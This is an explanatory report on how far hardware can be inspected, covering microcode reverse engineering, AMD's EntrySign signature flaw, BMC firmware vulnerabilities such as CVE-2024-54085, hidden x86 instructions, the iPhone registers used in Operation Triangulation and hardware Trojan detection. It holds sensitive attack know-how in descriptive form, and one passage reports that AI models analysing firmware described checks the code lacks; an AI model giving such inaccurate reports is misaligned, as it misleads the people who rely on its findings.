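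Manufacturers encrypt updates to protect their designs and to make it harder for attackers to learn from an update which flaws it fixes. Encryption also prevents the owner from checking what the update does. Signatures hinder inspectors too, as they did on the Management Engine, by preventing them from running test programs.

### The Bochum group and AMD's K8 and K10

Koppe and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum chose AMD's K8 and K10 processors, which came out between 2003 and 2013, because they knew of no other modern x86 chips on the market that lacked strong cryptographic protection for microcode updates. AMD had obfuscated the update files, but these processors verified updates only with a checksum. The group could therefore load its own updates, although at first it did not know what the bits meant.

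Koppe and colleagues wrote a minimal operating system, so that no other software would disturb the tests, and connected three computers to controllers that could restart them. They first located each instruction's microcode. They loaded a patch that always crashed, pointed a match register at one address after another, and ran the instruction each time. A crash meant that the instruction used that address. They then varied the bits in single micro-operations and watched the registers to learn which bits select the operation, its inputs and its constants. Each computer could run 190 tests a minute, but every crash delayed testing by 12 seconds.

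The resulting disassembler recognised about 40% of the micro-operations in AMD's own updates. The group explained that its list of operations was incomplete because it could not observe much of the processor's internal state.

In parallel, the group read the memory physically. They dissolved the package of a 2004 Sempron processor in acid, removed the upper layers by polishing and etching, and photographed the read-only memory with an electron microscope. Each bit depends on whether a vertical connection sits on the left or the right, and image software converted the photographs into ones and zeros. But the triads were not stored in the order of their microcode addresses, so the group still could not find the program for a given instruction.

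Kollenda, Koppe and colleagues (2018), in *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses*, solved this by comparing behaviour. They made a real processor execute the triads one address at a time, recorded how each changed the registers, and looked for the same changes when they ran the photographed triads through an emulator. AMD's updates had supplied only two matching pairs. The comparison produced 54, from which the group worked out the order of all 3,840 triads. Dust had made some spots unreadable, and the emulator could not handle micro-operations that use internal status registers.

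For still older chips, photographs taken with an ordinary microscope can be enough to recover the microcode. Adventures in PC Emulation's *Decoding the NEC V20 Microcode* (2026) started from a commissioned 5.6-gigapixel picture of a 1980s processor. The Sempron's 130-nanometre features were too fine to see with visible light.

In the Bochum work, the contents of the read-only memory differed between processors, even though the starting points of the instructions did not. Someone inspecting a particular machine therefore cannot rely fully on a reading from a different model, and reading the machine's own chip by this method destroys it.

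### Goldmont and the undocumented debug instructions

Ermolov, Goryachy and Sklyarov reached Intel's microcode through a debugging mode known as Red Unlock, without using a microscope. The mode should open only with Intel's authentication key. On Atom chips, however, the management engine and the main cores share one unlock state, so a flaw in the engine's firmware unlocked both. Other researchers applied the method to Skylake and Kaby Lake, two generations of Core processors, but there it unlocked only the engine.

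With the mode active, the three researchers copied the read-only memory and the patch memory, and wrote a disassembler. They inferred the meaning of micro-operations from their effects on registers and from leaked Intel lists. They published five data arrays, which they named "according to our guesses".

They also discovered two instructions, udbgrd and udbgwr, that are not in any Intel manual. On an unlocked processor, these let software read and write normally inaccessible internal components, including the microsequencer's memories. Researchers no longer needed a debugging cable, and Wang and colleagues used udbgwr to install their patches. Measurements with performance counters, which tally events inside the processor, suggest that the instructions exist on other Intel cores as well. Nobody has publicly unlocked any of those cores except the closely related Goldmont Plus.

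Borrello and colleagues turned these results into a set of tools. They extended Ghidra, a free program for reverse engineering, to translate Goldmont microcode into something closer to ordinary source code. They had to define the effects of 8,350 micro-operations, and they ran the unclear ones in isolation to see what each one did.

Their tracing tool places a small patch at one address at a time. If the microsequencer reaches that address, the patch records the time, removes its own match entry and lets the instruction continue. The tool repeats this for every possible address, then sorts the times to reconstruct the instruction's complete path, provided the instruction takes the same path on each run.

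The group used a tracing patch on Intel's confidential routine for installing microcode updates. A successful update would have erased the patch, so they damaged one byte of a genuine update's signature. The routine then ran almost to the end and failed the same way each time.

Borrello and colleagues found that the processor first copies the update into a protected area, apparently part of its own cache. It checks that the public key in the file matches a fingerprint stored in the chip, and derives a decryption key from a number in the file and a secret held in the chip. Then it decrypts the update and verifies the signature. The researchers tried several ways around these checks and could leak fragments of a decrypted update, but they never managed to forge one. Theirs was the first public review of the routine by anyone independent of Intel.

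### A small store that stayed closed

The 7,936 triads in Goldmont's read-only memory have up to 23,808 slots for micro-operations. At 48 bits each, plus a 32-bit sequence word per triad, that is about 175 KB. Spending a minute on each slot would take about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Version 11 of the Management Engine, which outsiders have made readable, has roughly 40 times as many instructions.

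Microcode has also grown much more slowly than transistor counts. Intel's 8086, built with 1978 technology, had 512 micro-instructions of 21 bits each, according to *How the 8086 processor's microcode engine works* (2022). Goldmont came nearly four decades later and has about 47 times as many slots, while the number of transistors in a processor grew from tens of thousands to billions. The size of the store therefore cannot explain why Goldmont's microcode stayed closed. Researchers could read it only after they unlocked a debugging mode.

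A minute per slot is optimistic. Intel saved space by letting different instructions share fragments of code, so a reader has to follow jumps throughout the microcode store. Some micro-operations still had no known meaning when Mosier and colleagues published examples in 2025.

The same group found new flaws in microcode that had been public for years. Goldmont always predicts that a conditional branch in its microcode will not be taken, and it proceeds on that basis until the condition is known. If the branch is part of a permission check, the processor can briefly work with data that the program is not allowed to see, and an attacker may be able to recover the data from side effects such as timing. One of the flaws exposed an internal buffer that software should not be able to read at any privilege level. Mosier and colleagues informed Intel in June 2024, but by January 2025 Intel had released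 no microcode updates in response.

*Fuzzilicon*, an automated testing system for Goldmont, has since rediscovered this class of flaw and found two more vulnerabilities. Its tests reached only 16.27% of the places where a patch can intercept the microcode, so there may well be other vulnerabilities.

Opacity explains why nobody outside Intel could start reading the microcode, and also some of the later trouble, because the circuits that carry out the micro-operations have no public description. But the flaws that Mosier and colleagues found were hard to see because they arise from the way a short program interacts with the processor's predictions and with whatever instructions come next. Even a tiny program has an enormous number of such combinations. A better analyst could make progress there, as *Fuzzilicon* already has.

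### EntrySign

AMD's protection for its newer processors was much weaker than Intel's on Goldmont. In 2025, Rizzo, Janke and colleagues at Google showed that they could run their own microcode on all AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 4. They called the flaw EntrySign, and it later proved to affect Zen 5 too.

As with the Management Engine's firmware, the manufacturer signs only a short fingerprint of the file, and the processor identifies the manufacturer's public key by its fingerprint. This is safe only if nobody can construct a second file or key with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers design hash functions to prevent this, and a hash function involves no secret.

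AMD instead used CMAC, a message authentication code, which lets two parties who share a secret key detect whether anyone has altered their messages. It does not protect against someone who has the key, because that person can change a message and then calculate a correction that restores the original authentication code.

Every Zen processor must contain the key to check updates, so extracting it from one chip would compromise all the others with the same key. The Google team extracted it from an old Zen 1 processor, then noticed it was the example key in a publication by the US standards agency NIST. AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4. Solar Designer (2025), on the oss-security mailing list, quoted the team as saying that it then produced new public keys with the same fingerprint as AMD's key, and a microcode patch with the same signature as a message AMD had signed.

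In an exchange archived by Openwall (2025), Solar Designer guessed that AMD used a textbook example key in its processors because its engineers had not realised that the key's secrecy mattered. If so, a standard, well-tested key would have seemed sensible.

A cryptographer with a one-page description of the scheme would probably have noticed the misuse of CMAC within minutes. AMD did not publish one, and the flaw remained from the first Zen processors in 2017 until Google reported it in September 2024. Koppe and colleagues wrote in 2017, citing a 2014 analysis, that AMD's then-current processors used "strong cryptographic algorithms" for updates. This was wrong for Zen, though it was reasonable to believe about a mechanism that nobody outside AMD could examine.

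Intel's routine on Goldmont was as secret as AMD's, yet it survived scrutiny by Borrello and colleagues, so a secret mechanism is not necessarily a bad one. But before researchers broke into both, an outsider had no good way to tell that Intel's design was sound and AMD's was broken. A buyer who trusted both manufacturers' assurances would have been misled about AMD's.

AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. An update to the Platform Security Processor puts the new check in place before the x86 cores can load a tampered patch. The fix became public early, in January 2025, when the board maker ASUS mentioned it on a download page. Owners need new boot firmware from their board's manufacturer to get the full repair, and Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that machines without it cannot load AMD's newer microcode. Linux can load the last compatible version, from October 2025,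 on those machines.

Those unrepaired machines are useful to researchers. *The Angry Path to Zen* (Kollenda, 2025) presented tools for writing and testing microcode on Zen 1 to Zen 5, with the best support for the first two generations. Kollenda's group had also photographed the read-only memory of a Zen 1 processor with an electron microscope and disassembled part of its contents. They could follow the routine that decrypts updates, but Kollenda said "there are still a lot of things we don't understand".

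### Processors that remain unread in late 2026

The largest gap in public knowledge of microcode is in Intel's main product lines. In January 2025, Mosier and colleagues knew of no Intel design with publicly available microcode except Goldmont, apparently not counting chips from the 1990s and earlier. No later publication seems to have changed this, so the microcode of the performance cores in modern Core and Xeon processors is still not public.

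One rotation instruction takes 18 or 19 micro-operations on Intel's Atom-type Goldmont core and its three successors, but 10 or 11 on every Intel performance core from 2011 to 2021. Mosier and colleagues inferred that the successors' microcode closely resembles Goldmont's. A similar count suggests a similar general structure, but it cannot show that two programs are the same.

The Goldmont route is also getting harder to use. Wang and colleagues found that the published unlocking methods failed on newer boards with the same processor core. They had to install an older version of the engine's firmware and alter the boot firmware to get past the board's checks.

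Intel continues to correct microcode that its customers cannot read. In February, Intel (2026) announced updates for a flaw that it described as "improper handling of values in the microcode flow" and rated as low in severity. An owner can install an update but, without the decryption key for that processor, must rely on Intel's description of what it changes.

Outsiders have copied the built-in microcode of AMD's K8 and Zen 1 processors and understood part of each. Nobody appears to have published the contents of the microcode read-only memory for Zen 2 to Zen 5, or for the generations between K10 and Zen. The Turin processor on the Gigabyte board belongs to Zen 5, so an attempt to inspect that server completely would currently fail at this layer.

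Updates for the newer AMD chips are more accessible than the built-in code. *SKYFALL*, a paper for a 2027 security conference, describes how privileged software can recover decrypted microcode patches from traces they leave in the processor's cache. AMD has registered this as a vulnerability. If AMD fixes it, inspectors will lose that source too.

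## Baseboard management controllers in servers

The firmware of a baseboard management controller (BMC) is much easier to obtain than a processor's microcode. On many server boards anyone can copy it with a cheap flash programmer, and much of it is ordinary Linux software. Even so, serious flaws have stayed in it for years, and buyers often don't know who wrote it.

### A second computer on the board

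A BMC is a chip with its own processor, main memory, flash memory and user accounts. Rapid7 (2013) described the usual design as an embedded Arm system running Linux, and most BMCs still fit that description. HPE's iLO is an exception, since it uses a commercial real-time operating system. The AST2600 on the Gigabyte board comes from ASPEED, whose chips many server makers use.

Some BMCs have a separate network port. Others share the server's port, so one cable and one set of firewall rules serve both the BMC and the server. According to *Lights Out* (2026), a conference talk by the security researcher HD Moore, the same chip supports either arrangement, and on several brands an administrator can switch between them with a single command.

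Administrators need the BMC most when the server is off or fails to start, so it can't depend on the server's main power. A standby line powers the BMC, its memory and its flash whenever the server is plugged in. The BMC starts before anyone presses the power button and keeps running after the operating system shuts down, until mains power is cut.

### Control over the host

An administrator can use the BMC to switch the server on and off, see its screen, send it keystrokes, replace its boot firmware, or start it from a disk image sent over the network. An attacker who controls the BMC can do the same. Security software on the server can't distinguish the attacker's keystrokes from the administrator's.

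A BMC's access to the server's main memory varies by model. According to the specification of IPMI, the older of two common protocols for managing servers, a BMC can have "full access to system memory and I/O space", as Schneier (2013) noted in *The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer*. HPE's iLO 4 can read and write main memory through a 16 MB window without the operating system detecting it. In 2019 researchers used this access to recover encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. An attacker needs more steps to reach main memory through an ASPEED chip, and the server's own memory protection can block the attempt.

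Some BMCs can also damage the hardware. *PMFault* (2023) reports destroying two Xeon processors by supplying 2.84 volts to parts specified for 1.52, according to *BMC&C* by the security company Eclypsium.

*PMFault* describes first copying the BMC firmware from a Supermicro board with a flash programmer. The firmware was neither encrypted nor signed, and one of its five partitions contained a Linux system. Firmware on a board like this is easy to extract and decode.

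It is harder to be sure that a copy of the firmware matches what is running, because a BMC reports its own firmware version. iLOBleed, an implant that researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021, faked firmware upgrades and stayed in place. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks doesn't remove such an implant, since the BMC has its own flash. To check for one, an inspector has to read that flash directly.

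### Who wrote the firmware

Several companies usually contribute to one BMC image. ASPEED supplies the chip, along with a boot loader and Linux drivers for it. A firmware company such as AMI (American Megatrends), whose product is called MegaRAC, adds management programs and open-source components and sells the result to server makers. The server maker then adapts and rebrands it. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* lists Asus, Dell, Gigabyte, HPE, Huawei, Lenovo and Nvidia among the companies whose devices include AMI's BMC products.

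*How an Old Bug in Lighttpd Gained New Life in AMI BMC* (2024), by the firmware security company Binarly, traces one component down this chain. Lighttpd is a small open-source web server that AMI builds into MegaRAC. In August 2018 its developers fixed an error that let an attacker read fragments of memory, but they did not request a CVE number, the public identifier that companies use to track flaws. AMI missed the fix. Intel later launched a server, the M70KLP, with the old version inside. In 2024 Binarly found the error in that server and then in three Lenovo models. Both manufacturers declined to fix it because they no longer supported the products.

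The error was fairly minor. Lighttpd's developers told the CERT Coordination Center, which handles such reports, that an attacker was very unlikely to obtain anything sensitive. But Intel's entry in CERT/CC's *Use-after-free vulnerability in lighttpd version 1.4.50 and earlier* (2024) says "Not Affected", on the grounds that its only affected device was past the end of its life. The centre added a correction below the entry, but a buyer who relied on the label would have wrongly concluded that no Intel device had the flaw.

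The brand on a server is also a poor guide to the origin of its BMC firmware. On the Supermicro board in *PMFault*, the login shell was labelled as a product of ATEN, another supplier. NIST lists NetApp storage equipment among the products affected by a flaw in AMI's code. Fudzilla called tracing the suppliers across different servers "a daunting task". Version labels can mislead as well. Moore found a 2025 build of Intel's BMC firmware whose web service was still labelled version 0.0.1 from December 2015. Without a reliable list of components from the manufacturer, a buyer has to unpack the firmware image and compare its files with known software.

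### CVE-2024-54085

The AMI flaw in NIST's list is CVE-2024-54085, which became public on 11 March 2025. It lets anyone who can reach a BMC's Redfish interface, the web-based successor to IPMI, create an administrator account without a password. MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), the official record, rates its severity at 10.0, the maximum. The flaw affects MegaRAC 12 before version 12.7 and MegaRAC 13 before version 13.5.

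A BMC has an internal network link to its own server, and some manufacturers allow requests over that link without a password. A script in MegaRAC decides whether a request came over that link. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* explains that the script took the sender's address from a part of the request that the sender can fill in. The web server added the real address after the sender's text, but the script used only what came first.

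Eclypsium confirmed the flaw to different standards on different products:

| Product | How Eclypsium confirmed the flaw |
|---|---|
| HPE Cray XD670 | On physical servers and in emulation |
| Asus RS720A-E11-RS24U | In emulation |
| An ASRockRack device | By analysing the code without running it |

Lenovo also published an advisory. AMI had patches ready, but each server maker had to build them into its own firmware, and each owner then had to take servers offline to install them. Eclypsium found roughly 1,000 possibly vulnerable BMCs on the public internet. Many more were presumably open to attackers already inside a company's network.

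In March 2025 Eclypsium knew of no attacks using the flaw. On 25 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and set a deadline of 16 July for repairs. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Creative Collaboration's *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* (2025) notes that CISA gave no further details. Outsiders therefore could not tell who had used the flaw or against whom.

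### Why the flaw lasted

The faulty script was easy to read because the firmware was not encrypted and a free tool could turn AMI's compiled script back into something close to source code. Eclypsium had also given a strong hint about where to look 20 months earlier, in July 2023, when it disclosed CVE-2023-34329, a flaw that let an attacker bypass the same kind of check with a false address. A second flaw, CVE-2023-34330, let an attacker run code on the BMC with full privileges through a development feature that AMI had left on by default.

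Eclypsium found the 2023 flaws in AMI source code that had leaked after a ransomware attack on Gigabyte. The company noted that the same errors are visible in decompiled firmware, so it could have found them without the leak. The leak mattered mainly because criminals might be studying the same files, which gave Eclypsium a reason to look. With the source code, its team needed only hours to develop working attacks.

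AMI's 2023 patch fixed the original error. Eclypsium could not determine whether the 2025 flaw came from an incomplete repair or from a change elsewhere, because the flaw arises from how several components interact. Someone reading only the script could not have found it without knowing how the web server handles the sender's text. Supermicro had a similar problem in 2025, when an incomplete patch from January left a way to install malicious firmware (Goodin, 2025, *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*).

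The delay probably occurred because few people had both a reason and the time to read this code. Scale and opacity don't explain it very well. AMI sells to server makers, which want working firmware on schedule, and server owners receive the firmware as one part among many. Publishing source code does not solve this by itself, as Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) illustrates with a flaw in widely used open-source boot firmware.

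### A survey of 40 vendors in 2026

Moore's talk in August 2026 is the best evidence of what happens when someone reads BMC firmware on a large scale. Using AI models for much of the work, he examined 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors of BMCs and similar remote-management devices. Standard tools unpacked 168 of them into complete file systems without any secret keys, including at least one version from each of 33 vendors.

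The other 114 were not necessarily encrypted. HPE's iLO firmware, for example, is a single 24 MB program without a file system. A standard analysis tool misread its structure and reported about 672 functions that did not exist, so Moore first had to reconstruct the memory layout.

The project used 38 billion tokens, the units of text that AI models process, in one month. Unpacking and analysis used only 5% of them, while measuring how many devices were exposed used half. By the end, Moore had 123 confirmed findings, 23 of them critical or high in severity, and 396 write-ups of failed experiments.

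He also gave eight AI models the same piece of decompiled HPE code and checked their reports line by line against a list of 12 weaknesses. Six were found by all eight models, but two were each found by only one model. Some reports also described checks that the code does not contain. One reading by one model would therefore have been unreliable, although several models together found everything on the list. The list came from the project, so it cannot be used to identify weaknesses that all the models missed.

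runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research*, from the company Moore founded, names OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu as affected. Some of the errors had been within reach of any reader for years. In several products, the BMC decided whether to check and decrypt a command by looking at a label the sender had written, as TechSpot reported.

The most widespread weakness is well known, but closer reading would not have prevented it, because every BMC that follows the IPMI specification has it. IPMI requires a BMC to send a value computed from the user's password before the user has logged in, and an attacker can then test guesses against that value offline. The researcher Dan Farmer made this public in 2013. In Moore's scan, 24,129 of the 40,634 internet hosts that answered IPMI requests still gave out such values. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands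 of data center management*, reported a separate count of more than 36,000 exposed BMCs.

### The Supermicro allegation

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards during manufacture. The chips supposedly worked through the BMC and had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources and did not present an altered board for others to examine.

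Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story, and American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro then hired an outside firm, which tested a sample of current and older boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021.

The public evidence favours the companies. One altered board could have proved the central claim, but nobody has publicly produced one in eight years. Still, finding some boards clean cannot disprove a claim about others, especially if the attackers chose their targets. People who distrusted Supermicro also had little reason to trust the findings of a firm it had paid. Inspection could have settled the matter for everyone only if the accusers had identified particular machines and both sides had examined them.

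An attacker could have altered a server's firmware instead of adding a chip. In 2019 Eclypsium rented a server from IBM, put a backdoor into one of its microcontrollers and returned the machine for other customers to use. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro Servers Can Be Easily Backdoored After All* noted that this did not confirm Bloomberg's story. Still, looking for unfamiliar parts on a board is not enough, because altered firmware leaves the board looking the same.

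### OpenBMC and Oxide's service processor

OpenBMC is an open-source Linux system for BMCs. Moore expects it to become the standard and says its users include Supermicro, Dell, Nvidia, H3C and the operators of the largest data centres. Anyone can read the source code of its management programs and the history of changes to them. When Google reported a flaw of severity 10.0 in 2021, the project fixed it in five published changes. Outsiders can still check those changes, whereas they have to compare compiled files to check AMI's repairs.

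OpenBMC still has serious flaws. In September, runZero disclosed ways to bypass its login and gain higher privileges (todb, *Lights Out*, 2026). IBM's version had two more flaws this year. One let users with read-only access make themselves administrators (Enginsight, *CVE-2026-7868*), and the other let an administrator run arbitrary code through the firmware update process (Lutra Security, *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution*, 2026).

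The published source also leaves out the code that manufacturers add to their own products, so an inspector has to compare the image on the board with one built from the public files. The BMC chip's circuits and built-in boot code remain closed.

The server company Oxide replaced the conventional BMC in its servers with a simpler service processor, a microcontroller that handles power and monitoring. It runs Hubris, a small operating system that Oxide wrote and published. An inspector has much less code to read than in a full Linux system with a web server. However, Oxide buys the microcontroller from a chip maker, and the chip's circuit design is not public.

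Neither approach makes the rest of the server open to inspection. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) described a system with open boot firmware that still did not protect against altered firmware in the BMC, the Management Engine, graphics processors, network cards or disks. Opening the BMC addresses only the first of these.

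## Undocumented functions and altered circuits in silicon

An inspector who gets past the manufacturer's protections can copy microcode and firmware, but not circuits. To look for anything a chip's manual leaves out, an inspector can run the chip and watch its behaviour, or open it and compare the silicon with the design.

### A search for hidden x86 instructions

An x86 instruction can be 1 to 15 bytes long. Fifteen bytes are 120 bits, so there are 2^120 patterns, or about 1.3 × 10^36. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 4 × 10^19 years. The security researcher Christopher Domas nevertheless found a way to search nearly all the patterns that matter. He described the method in *Breaking the x86 ISA* (2017) and released it as a free program called sandsifter.

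Most of the patterns differ only in the constants they contain. An instruction that adds 5 to a register works in the same way as one that adds 6. Sandsifter skips most of these variations by watching how many bytes the processor uses:

1. It starts with 15 zero bytes and runs them. The processor treats the first two as an instruction and ignores the rest.
2. It adds one to the last byte of that instruction and runs the result.
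3. If the instruction's length or the resulting error changes, it continues from the new last byte.
4. After trying all 256 values of a byte, it moves to the byte before.

A four-byte constant therefore takes about a thousand tests instead of 4.3 billion. In Domas's scans, about 100 million of the original 10^36 candidates remained.

Domas's program, Sandsifter, had to find the length of instructions that no manual describes. It placed the first byte of each candidate at the end of a block of executable memory and the rest in a non-executable block. If the processor needed more bytes, it reported an error at the boundary. Sandsifter then moved the candidate back by one byte and tried again until that error disappeared. This works even for instructions reserved for the operating system, because the processor reads the whole instruction before rejecting it. The processor also reports different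 errors for forbidden and nonexistent instructions.

Domas scanned nine processors, including chips from Intel, AMD, VIA and Transmeta, and found undocumented instructions in all the major makes. Most of them look harmless. On an Intel Core i7 from 2012, some seem to duplicate documented instructions, and Intel added others to its manual in December 2016 as placeholders that do nothing. But one processor had an instruction that let any ordinary program freeze the whole machine. Domas did not name that processor because its maker had not had time to respond.

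The scans also revealed errors in the tools that inspectors use. When a certain prefix precedes a jump instruction, Intel processors read four more bytes, but most disassemblers read only two. From that point on, the disassembler's listing no longer matches what the processor executes. Domas used this to write a program that printed "benign" in a widely used emulator and "malicious" on a real processor. Nobody had planted the error, but it misleads inspectors in the same way as a disassembler altered by an attacker.

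Sandsifter shows that an instruction exists and how long it is, but not everything it does. Since it skips most constants, it would probably miss an instruction that behaves differently for one particular constant. It also sets the registers to zero before each test, so it would miss a function that depends on a nonzero register value.

### The hidden core in a VIA processor

A year later, in *GOD MODE unlocked*, Domas (2018) presented a much more serious discovery: a second core with its own instruction set inside the VIA C3, an x86 processor. According to his project description, *rosenbridge*, commands to this core bypass all memory protections and privilege checks. The core can also reach the main processor's registers and execution pipeline, which neither the Management Engine nor the Platform Security Processor can do.

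Switching the core on should require the operating system's privileges, but on some machines it was on by default, so any program could change the kernel. Wagenseil reported in *Hacker Finds Hidden 'God Mode' on Old x86 CPUs* that Domas knew of the core only in C3 "Nehemiah" chips from 2003. VIA sold the C series for uses including cash machines, shop tills and medical equipment.

Domas called the core a backdoor, but its existence does not show why VIA built it. His earlier scans had included two VIA processors, neither of them a C3. According to Hackaday's *Unlocking God Mode on x86 Processors* (2019), he automated checking x86 instructions for this project once he had an idea what to look for. He was fortunate that the core did not require a password.

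### Secret triggers

Suppose a designer makes a hidden function respond only when a register contains one secret 64-bit value. There are 2^64 possible values, about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion tries per second, testing them all would take about 585 years. On average, a tester would find the right one after half that time.

A million chips working in parallel would finish in about five hours, so 64 bits may not be enough against a wealthy government. With 128 bits, the same million chips would need about 10^16 years.

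The circuit the designer has to add grows much more slowly. Recognising a fixed 64-bit value takes 63 two-input gates and some inverters, or fewer than 500 transistors. A 128-bit version needs about twice as many. Either circuit would be a negligible part of a chip like Nvidia's Rubin.

These figures understate the difficulty, because they assume the tester knows which register matters and which instruction reads it, and will notice when the function responds. A designer could also require several values in a particular order. Testing faster would help very little, since modern encryption relies on the same arithmetic to resist guessing. But someone who can see the circuit doesn't have to guess the value, because they can read it from the gates in the netlist that compare the register with a constant.

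### The Apple registers in Operation Triangulation

Attackers have used an undocumented function in the chips of Apple's iPhones. They did so in a spying campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky, whose own researchers were among the targets, named Operation Triangulation. Each attack began with an iMessage whose attachment ran malicious code without any action by the phone's owner. *Operation Triangulation* (Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin, 2023) describes the four previously unknown vulnerabilities that the attackers combined.

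One vulnerability gave the attackers access to the iPhone's entire physical memory. But recent iPhones have hardware that protects the most sensitive parts of the kernel's memory even from someone with that access. To get past this protection, the attackers used hardware registers that appeared in no known document or firmware.

A processor controls the other units on its chip by reading and writing addresses that map to registers in those units. The attackers wrote 64 bytes of data, a destination address and a short check value to such registers. The hardware then copied the data to the destination, bypassing the protection. Apple's A12 to A16 chips contain this function.

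Boris Larin searched for the addresses in the hardware lists included with Apple's firmware, in Apple's public source code, in the kernel and its extensions, in the boot loader, and in the firmware of other processors on the chip. He found no reference to them. But most of the addresses lay between two ranges that belong to the graphics unit's coprocessor, and the attackers' program began by changing the graphics unit's power setting. When Larin accessed the registers himself, that coprocessor crashed.

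Larin identified one group of registers as a debugging interface, most of it designed by Arm, but he could not identify the group that did the copying. The coprocessor's firmware was not encrypted, but it contained nothing about these registers. Apple's M1 chip for Macs has the same function, so he monitored that address range while macOS was running and found no accesses.

Larin and colleagues first guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory used the function for debugging or testing, or that Apple had included it by mistake. In January 2024 they added hardware hacker Hector Martin's discovery that the check value was an error-correcting code, which lets hardware detect and repair damaged bits. They concluded from this that the function gives direct access to the processor's cache. The use of an error-correcting code makes a testing purpose more likely, since a designer who wanted to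 keep outsiders out would have chosen a secret key instead.

It is harder to explain how the attackers learned to use the function. The check value has only 20 bits, so there are about a million possibilities, and someone could work out its lookup table by trial and error. But that person would first have to know that the function exists, what each register does, and in what order to use them. The information may instead have appeared by accident in firmware or source code that Apple later withdrew. Larin had once exploited a similar function in Sony's PlayStation disc drives, and he understood that function because older firmware used it. He doubted that any firmware Apple had released to customers ever used this one.

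Some readers of Kaspersky's account suspected a deliberate backdoor. The Russian government blamed the United States for the campaign and accused it of hacking thousands of Apple phones, but Apple denied these claims (The Record, *Spyware attack chain used previously unknown iPhone hardware feature, report says*). A leak from inside Apple or one of its suppliers would explain the attackers' detailed knowledge more easily than trial and error would, but there is no public evidence of one.

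After Kaspersky reported the function, Apple added the address ranges to a list that the kernel checks before it lets software use an address. The circuits are still in every phone with these chips.

An inspector who read all of an iPhone's software would have found nothing about the registers. An inspector who tried every address might have noticed that some of them crash the graphics coprocessor, but wouldn't have learned from the crashes what the registers are for.

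### Four chips compared with their layouts

Most companies that design chips do not make them. They send the layout, a file with the position and shape of every part, to a factory called a foundry. A dishonest foundry, or someone who intercepts the file, could alter the circuit. Researchers call such a malicious alteration a hardware Trojan.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, is the best public test of whether an inspector could find an altered circuit. Puschner, Moos and colleagues from Bochum and Louvain examined four chips whose smallest features measured 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the group also had the layouts.

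The group could not alter finished chips, so it altered the layouts. For each chip, a "red team" made ten changes to the layout at random positions. A "blue team" then compared the chip with the altered layout without knowing what the changes were or where to find them. The changes involved standard cells, the ready-made blocks from which designers assemble logic. In four places per chip, the silicon contained a logic cell where the layout showed only filler, and in six it contained a different logic cell from the one shown. In total, the red team changed 40 cells out of 3,410,580.

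The blue team worked in five steps:

1. It removed the silicon from the back of the chip by milling and etching, until the lowest layer of the circuit was exposed.
2. It photographed this layer with a scanning electron microscope. The 65 nm chip required 4,225 images.
3. It joined the images and aligned them with the layout, correcting for slight distortions.
4. It cut out the picture of every cell. Where the layout showed filler, software looked for vias, the small vertical connections to the wiring above, because only logic cells have them.
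5. It compared each logic cell with a reference picture of a cell that had the same label in the layout.

| Feature size | Cells | Area examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.089 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.848 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
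| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.052 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.962 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. The researchers hoped to find the three changes they had missed by using a clean room, a microscope built for chips and better software.

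### Cells that look the same

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with better software. They combined 50 examples of each cell type into a map of its vias, instead of comparing each cell with a single reference picture, and this removed most of the noise. The method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed, and reduced the false alarms for replaced cells on the 28 nm chip from 343 to 91. On the 65 nm chip it did much worse than the old method, with more than 5,000 false alarms, because it mistook bright spots in the images for vias.

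Puschner's red team had picked replacement cells at random, but a careful attacker would choose two cells that look the same but do different things. Dorschel and colleagues then compared all pairs of equal width. They found five pairs whose vias match exactly at 28 nm, one at 40 nm and one at 90 nm. The closest pair at 65 nm differed slightly.

In nearly all of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output from the other. For example, an inverter flips its input bit, while a buffer passes it on unchanged. At 28 nm, the two can have identical vias.

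Two such swaps disabled the privilege check in the 28 nm layout of a small open-source processor, giving every program full control. The 65 nm version needed three swaps, between cells that were merely similar. The group did not manufacture either processor. A simple test would have exposed both changes, since any program could perform forbidden operations. A version that waited for a secret trigger would require replacing many more cells.

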